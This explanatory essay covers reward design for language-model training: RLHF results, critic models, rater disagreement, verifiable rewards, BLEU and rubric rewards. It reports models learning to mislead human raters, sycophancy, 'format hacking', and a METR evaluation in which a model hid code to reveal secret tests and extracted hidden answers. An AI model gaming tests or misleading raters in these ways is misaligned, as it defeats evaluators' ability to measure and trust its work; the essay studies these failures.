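A model trained for approval might also learn to make its wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten minutes to judge a program. They approved the model's outputs more often after its training, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct.

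In one version of the story task, the reward model was trained on votes from people comparing chatbots online. People approved 47% of the language model's wrong answers before it was trained with this reward model and 70% afterwards. They also became more confident in some of their wrong judgments. When the researchers instead rewarded the language model for correct answers, its wrong answers misled people much less often.

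Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the set-up made this result almost inevitable. The training program cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could reward only how plausible an answer sounded.

They repeated the training with the full stories and a newer language model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with a reward model that had again learned from general preferences. Most of the gain came from the full stories, since accuracy stayed close to chance when they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes.

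*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team that real raters often don't have time to check a long document either. The point is fair, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer. Chandna and colleagues studied only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They also found cut-off text in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the result there.

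The original experiment is best read as showing what happens when neither the model nor the reward can check the facts. The critique makes ordinary RLHF look better on the story task, but it doesn't settle the question for programs or problems that experts find hard.

### Giving the raters help

If raters make mistakes because they can't check an answer properly, developers can help them check. For example, a second language model could flag that a translated medical instruction is missing a "not" from the original. The rater then only has to confirm the fault, which is much easier than finding it.

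McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) trained models to write critiques of this kind for code. For code with mistakes that a language model had made naturally, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

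The critics also invented bugs, which could mislead a rater who would otherwise have been right. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. This is good evidence that critics can help people judge code, where a person can often confirm a bug once someone has pointed it out. It is weaker evidence for advice or essays, where a critique may be a matter of opinion.

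Help can also make people less careful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that it is hard to meaningfully help judges who have seen the output of an AI system that is usually right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a related difficulty in fact-checking. People need the most help with claims that the AI is unsure about, but the paper's AI assistant was significantly less accurate than the human raters on those claims.

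Using a critic model to help raters moves the specification problem again, since someone has to train the critic and decide what counts as a fault. This isn't necessarily circular, because the critic only has to point out something the rater can verify, and developers can measure how often the faults it reports are real.

### One score for people who disagree

Some disagreements would remain even if every rater had all the facts. Suppose 60 nurses and 40 patients compare a short explanation of how to take some tablets with a detailed one. The nurses slightly prefer the short one, but the patients find it almost useless.

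| | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of 60 nurses | 5 | 4 |
| Rating from each of 40 patients | 1 | 5 |
| Average rating | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Share of comparisons won | 60% | 40% |

A reward model trained on the ratings would score the detailed version higher, but one trained on the comparisons would favour the short version, because comparisons count each person's choice equally, however strongly they feel. Recruiting 60 patients and 40 nurses would reverse the result of the comparisons, so the developer who hires the raters partly decides what counts as a good explanation.

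Optimisation then amplifies the majority's preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the short version wins 60% of comparisons, its reward is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 points. If the starting policy writes both versions equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ writes the short one 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the short one 98% of the time, so the patients almost never get the explanation they need.

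The reward model can't show that there are two groups, because it would learn the same 0.41 from 100 people who were all slightly unsure. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate more precise.

Developers can model the disagreement instead. They could include who gave each judgement in the reward model's input so that it learns separate scores for nurses and patients, or train it to predict the whole spread of ratings rather than a single number. If raters' groups aren't recorded, a statistical model could cluster raters who make similar choices. Each approach needs more data, since every group has to supply enough judgements to learn from.

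Someone must still decide what to do with the separate scores. Maximising the average favours the detailed version here, and so does protecting the less satisfied group, whose rating would be 4 instead of 1. A majority vote favours the short version. Sharma and colleagues point to work in which Michiel Bakker and others fine-tuned language models to find agreement among people with diverse preferences.

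The assistant could also give each person the version they prefer, which would earn a 5 from everybody. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the problem this would address, which is that a single default can't capture every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Adapting to each person works well for length and tone. But someone who believes a medical myth may prefer to hear it confirmed, so an assistant that adapts to every preference would be sycophantic by design. Developers would have to decide which preferences the assistant should follow, and a reward model can't make that decision for them.

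### Can a flawed judge beat a flawed formula?

Defenders of human feedback can accept most of this criticism. They argue that every available reward has faults, so showing that raters make mistakes isn't enough. The alternative has to be better, and for open-ended writing it usually hasn't been. In Stiennon's experiments, for instance, the learned reward remained a better guide to quality under optimisation than ROUGE did. Sharma's raters tended to favour agreement, but they also rewarded truth, which no overlap score measures directly.

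The corrected story experiment also counts in their favour. A reward model based on people's online votes on chatbots raised accuracy by 23 percentage points, even though the voters weren't judging answers about these stories and had plenty of opportunity to reward style over substance.

Critics reply, with good reason, that a judge's faults are harder to notice. When Paulus's team trained on ROUGE alone, the summaries were so broken that any reader could reject them. A model that exploits the weaknesses of human judges produces text that looks good to humans, including the developers who check it. This argument, made by Wen and colleagues, holds even if their experiment exaggerated the effect. A flawed judge could therefore be better on average and still cause more harm in the cases that people miss.

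A fair test would need tasks where experts can establish the right answer but ordinary raters can't easily check it, such as summarizing long medical reports. Researchers would train one version of a model on the best reward they could write by hand and another version of the same model on a reward learned from ordinary raters. A third could learn from raters who have a critic's help. A fourth should imitate human-written examples, because people could spend the rating hours writing examples instead. All four should use the same amount of human time, including the time spent designing the hand-written reward.

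The researchers would also have to decide, without seeing the experts' answers, when to stop training each version, since a developer wouldn't have those answers. Experts who had supplied none of the feedback would then judge the results, taking as much time as they needed. The researchers should count serious errors separately from average quality and record how many of those errors the ordinary raters had approved.

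## When does a written reward work as well or better?

The argument for human feedback is that nobody can write a good reward for some tasks. Arithmetic is different because a program can grade it. If the answer to a sum is 42, the program compares the model's answer with 42, and a reader's opinion would add nothing. Since late 2024, developers have trained language models on many tasks that a program can grade. Some researchers have also gone back to BLEU and other automatic scores for tasks that seemed to need human judgement.

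### Answers that a program can check

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, called this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model earns a reward only if a program confirms that its answer is correct. Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers trained the models by imitation, then on preferences with DPO, and finally on verifiable rewards. The last stage covered mathematics problems and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, got these scores after each stage:

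| Test | Imitation | DPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, win rate) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

Preference training raised the chat score by 19 points but made the model worse at competition mathematics. The last stage, training with verifiable rewards, more than reversed that loss and hardly changed the chat score. The model got slightly worse at programming, which that stage didn't cover.

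In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, without first showing it any human solutions to imitate. For math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran its code against test cases. The model also earned credit for putting its reasoning between two markers.

R1-Zero learned by GRPO, with 16 attempts at each question. Besides comparing each reward $r_i$ with the group's average, DeepSeek divides by the standard deviation:

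$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

If four of 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the starting model must already succeed occasionally.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Nobody had rated its reasoning or shown it how to reason, although its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics. This is very strong evidence that a written reward can be enough when a question has one known answer.

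DeepSeek's researchers did not use reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during long training runs. Retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy also takes more computing power and complicates the process. A comparison with a known answer stays accurate however much the policy changes.

However, a reward that checks only the answer can reward bad reasoning. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and a program that checks the result would reward this invalid method. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, the researchers added another written reward, based on the share of words in the intended language. It slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people prefer text they can read.

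Written rewards also take work to set up. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that trainers must build a specialised environment for each task, such as a copy of the steps a customer takes on a banking website. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, told him that over half its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably under a quarter six months earlier. This is one vendor's estimate and doesn't separate written rewards from learned ones.

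### Why DeepSeek kept a learned reward for helpfulness

R1-Zero was much weaker at writing and open-ended questions, for which DeepSeek had no dependable check. The company therefore trained a reward model for R1 on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the order of the responses randomised. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and kept the winning and losing responses similar in length overall. The reward was therefore learned from a language model's preferences rather than people's.

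They used this reward in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because they found that training with it for longer could lead the policy to exploit it. During that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on ArenaHard, another test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its AIME accuracy rose only slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%.

The ArenaHard gain probably overstates the improvement that people would notice. GPT-4 graded that test, and DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs with ArenaHard's own prompt format. The policy may partly have learned to write answers that language-model judges score highly.

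### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

DeepSeek's results leave the usual case for human feedback mostly intact, since its proponents had not claimed that arithmetic needs human raters. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with that case. It used BLEU, which had been a poor guide to the quality of individual translations, to train models to follow general instructions.

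The researchers first tested how often BLEU scores match people's preferences. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' responses, and had several language models write reference responses.

| Method of choosing the better response | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer one | 65.1% |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
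| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the last figure.) Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave over 72% agreement, but one from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is worse than choosing the longer response. BLEU did poorly on mathematics because the same answer can be written in many ways.

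The researchers then trained three models on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's responses overlapped least with the references. They used GRPO with either BLEU or the smaller reward model, and compared the results with simply training on the references to imitate them. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following tests.

| Training | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
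|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Choshen found that a constant reward could raise BLEU in translation, which makes the random rewards a useful control here. They did little for one model and harmed another, so the gains from using BLEU as a reward depended on the information in the score.

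A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, graded all four tests. Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of responses from the larger Qwen model, without knowing which training method had produced which response. One found the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the response from the model trained with a reward model in the remaining 47.5%, and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained model's, because the 52.5% includes ties. Chang and colleagues conclude that people found the two equally good. The evidence shows that they were close, but the sample is too small and the annotators disagreed too much to show that they were equal.

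### Translation trained on automatic metrics

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied DeepSeek's recipe to translation between English and Chinese. A program gave the model −3 if it didn't put its reasoning and translation in the required format. Otherwise the model earned 1 point plus a quality score, which was BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of the two. COMETKiwi is a model trained on human ratings to estimate translation quality.

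The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters. XCOMET is another learned metric, which the researchers didn't use in training.

| Reward | BLEU, into Chinese | COMETKiwi, into Chinese | XCOMET, into Chinese | XCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 | 85.0 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 82.1 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 | 86.1 |
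| Both | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 | 86.2 |

Training with BLEU as the only reward raised BLEU by nine points for translation into Chinese but barely changed XCOMET. For translation from Chinese, XCOMET fell. Adding the score learned from human ratings to the reward gave much better XCOMET results, so the experiment is better evidence for using previously collected human ratings than for using written rewards.

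The main results include no human judgements of the translations, and XCOMET may miss the same mistakes as COMETKiwi because the two are closely related. Feng and colleagues describe the mixed version as on a par with GPT-4o because it averaged 62.25 across all three metrics, compared with 61.86 for GPT-4o, but two of those metrics had served as its reward. On XCOMET alone, it scored slightly higher than GPT-4o but lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

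### Why BLEU did better this time

Training on overlap scores had not visibly improved Google's translator in earlier work, and it had made Paulus's summaries much worse. Chang and colleagues credit their better results to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms, though their experiments don't show how much each contributed.

The starting point probably matters. A pretrained model already writes fluent sentences, so a short run of training on BLEU is less likely to turn them into fragments. Its responses to these prompts were also far from the references, so a crude score could still improve them, as it did for Shen's weak translator in 2015.

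Long responses also give BLEU more text to compare with the reference. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response with the right figure, 6.1 billion, matched the reference on that figure and the two language headings, and scored 0.18. A response with wrong figures scored 0.10. But in a one-line medical instruction, a missing "not" still lowers the BLEU score very little.

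BLEU also needs a good reference response to compare against. People wrote 45% of the references in the main experiment, and language models such as ChatGPT, itself trained on human feedback, wrote the rest. BLEU can therefore replace a reward model where good references exist, and it takes far less compute. But it gives its highest score to a copy of the reference, so it can't score a better response any higher.

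### Written criteria applied by a model

Developers can also describe a good response in words and have a language model judge whether a response fits the description. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, did this with a short list of principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own responses according to the principles, then chose between pairs of responses to provide training data for a reward model. People still gave feedback on helpfulness, but not on harmfulness. The method was attractive partly because developers could change the principles without collecting new human labels, and because anyone could read them.

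General principles leave a lot to the judge's interpretation. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead gave each question its own list of criteria, called a rubric. If $c_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With a single criterion that a program can check, this is just a verifiable reward.

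One question in their dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows how two invented responses score on a shortened version of the rubric, with the weights from the experiments. One works through the formula and recommends all 780 units. The other briefly recommends 150 and explains why.

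| Criterion | Weight | Detailed but dangerous | Short but safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to give only part of the dose | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation before adjusting the dose | 0.7 | Arguably | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Mentions that the acidosis is severe and needs care | 0.3 | Arguably | No |
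| Avoids overlooking the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.32 to 0.51** | **0.49** |

With a lenient judge, the dangerous response scores higher. A developer could prevent this by making the safe dose a condition for any reward, but only if they foresee the problem. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle. They got better results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten, letting the judge decide how to weigh the criteria.

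### Who writes the criteria, and do they beat preference labels?

In most of these experiments, the criteria came from language models that could see a reference answer. To compare them with criteria written by physicians, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations. They then tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
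|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark out of ten, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model can apparently write rubrics about as useful as a physician's if it has a good answer to work from. Rubrics written without one were barely better than comparing responses with a reference answer, although the paper calls the difference significant. An expert is still needed, but to write the reference answer instead of the rubric.

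A separate rubric for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. This fits the original case for human feedback quite well. Nobody wrote down what makes medical answers good in general, but people and models could often say what a particular answer should contain. They found it harder to predict mistakes. Removing the criteria about likely mistakes made no difference to the score, and the researchers suggest that anticipating them takes human intuition and expertise.

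HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, which favours models trained on them, and the main comparisons used the same judge, GPT-4o mini, for training and testing. Multiple-choice science questions are a more independent test. On these, training with rubrics beat training on scores the judge gave without them by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

The experiment shows that rubrics improve a language model's judging, but not that they beat preference labels, because none of the comparisons includes a reward model trained on human preferences. Viswanathan and colleagues claim in the title of a 2025 paper that checklists are better than reward models, but even beating one reward model wouldn't show that in general, because the result depends on whose preferences the reward model learned and how many.

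Work in 2026 has tried to involve experts again and to combine different kinds of reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from subject specialists to guide the criteria for training agents. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) aims to exploit the difference in difficulty between producing a good response and checking one. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematics.

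### Models exploit written checks too

A written reward can measure something accurately and still fail to encourage the behavior its designers want. Feng's team rewarded translation models for putting their reasoning between two markers, hoping they would think before translating. Models from the Llama and Tower families often wrote a stock phrase or almost nothing there, which earned the same credit because the program could not distinguish reasoning from filler. The researchers call this "format hacking". It did little harm in this case, since models trained without a reasoning section translated about as well.

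Programming tests have similar gaps. Suppose a developer rewards a model when its program sorts three lists correctly. If the model finds those lists, it can write a program that prints stored copies of the sorted versions. That program will pass every test but can't sort any other list.

METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, found this kind of behaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave the model a series of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time.

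In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same set-up, and the estimate depended enormously on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
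|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

This was an evaluation rather than training, and it doesn't show how the model learned to cheat. But developers use the same kind of test in training, where a successful, undetected exploit would earn a reward and become more likely. To correct its scores, METR had to decide which solutions broke the rules, because the tests didn't identify them.

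### Matching the reward to the task

The best starting point depends on whether developers can check success with a program, describe it in advance, or only recognise it when they see it. Many requests combine these. For example, a user may want a funny speech of exactly 200 words, and a program can check the length but not whether the speech is funny.

| Task | How people can establish success | Reward to try first | Main risk |
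|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer | Check it | Comparison with the answer | Right answers from faulty reasoning |
| Programming | Check it, as far as the tests go | Tests that the model can't see or change | Code that exploits the tests |
| Length, format or language of a reply | Check it | A hand-written rule | Empty compliance |
| Medical or scientific explanations | Describe it, question by question | Criteria based on expert answers | High marks for a response with one dangerous error |
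| Everyday requests with good reference responses | Describe it by example | Similarity to the references, or a reward model | Near-copies that get a fact wrong |
| Translation | Describe part of it with a reference, and recognise the rest | A metric learned from human ratings, perhaps with BLEU | Fluent text with the wrong meaning |
| Fiction, humour, tone and small talk | Only recognise it | Human ratings or comparisons | Flattery, and text that pleases at first glance |
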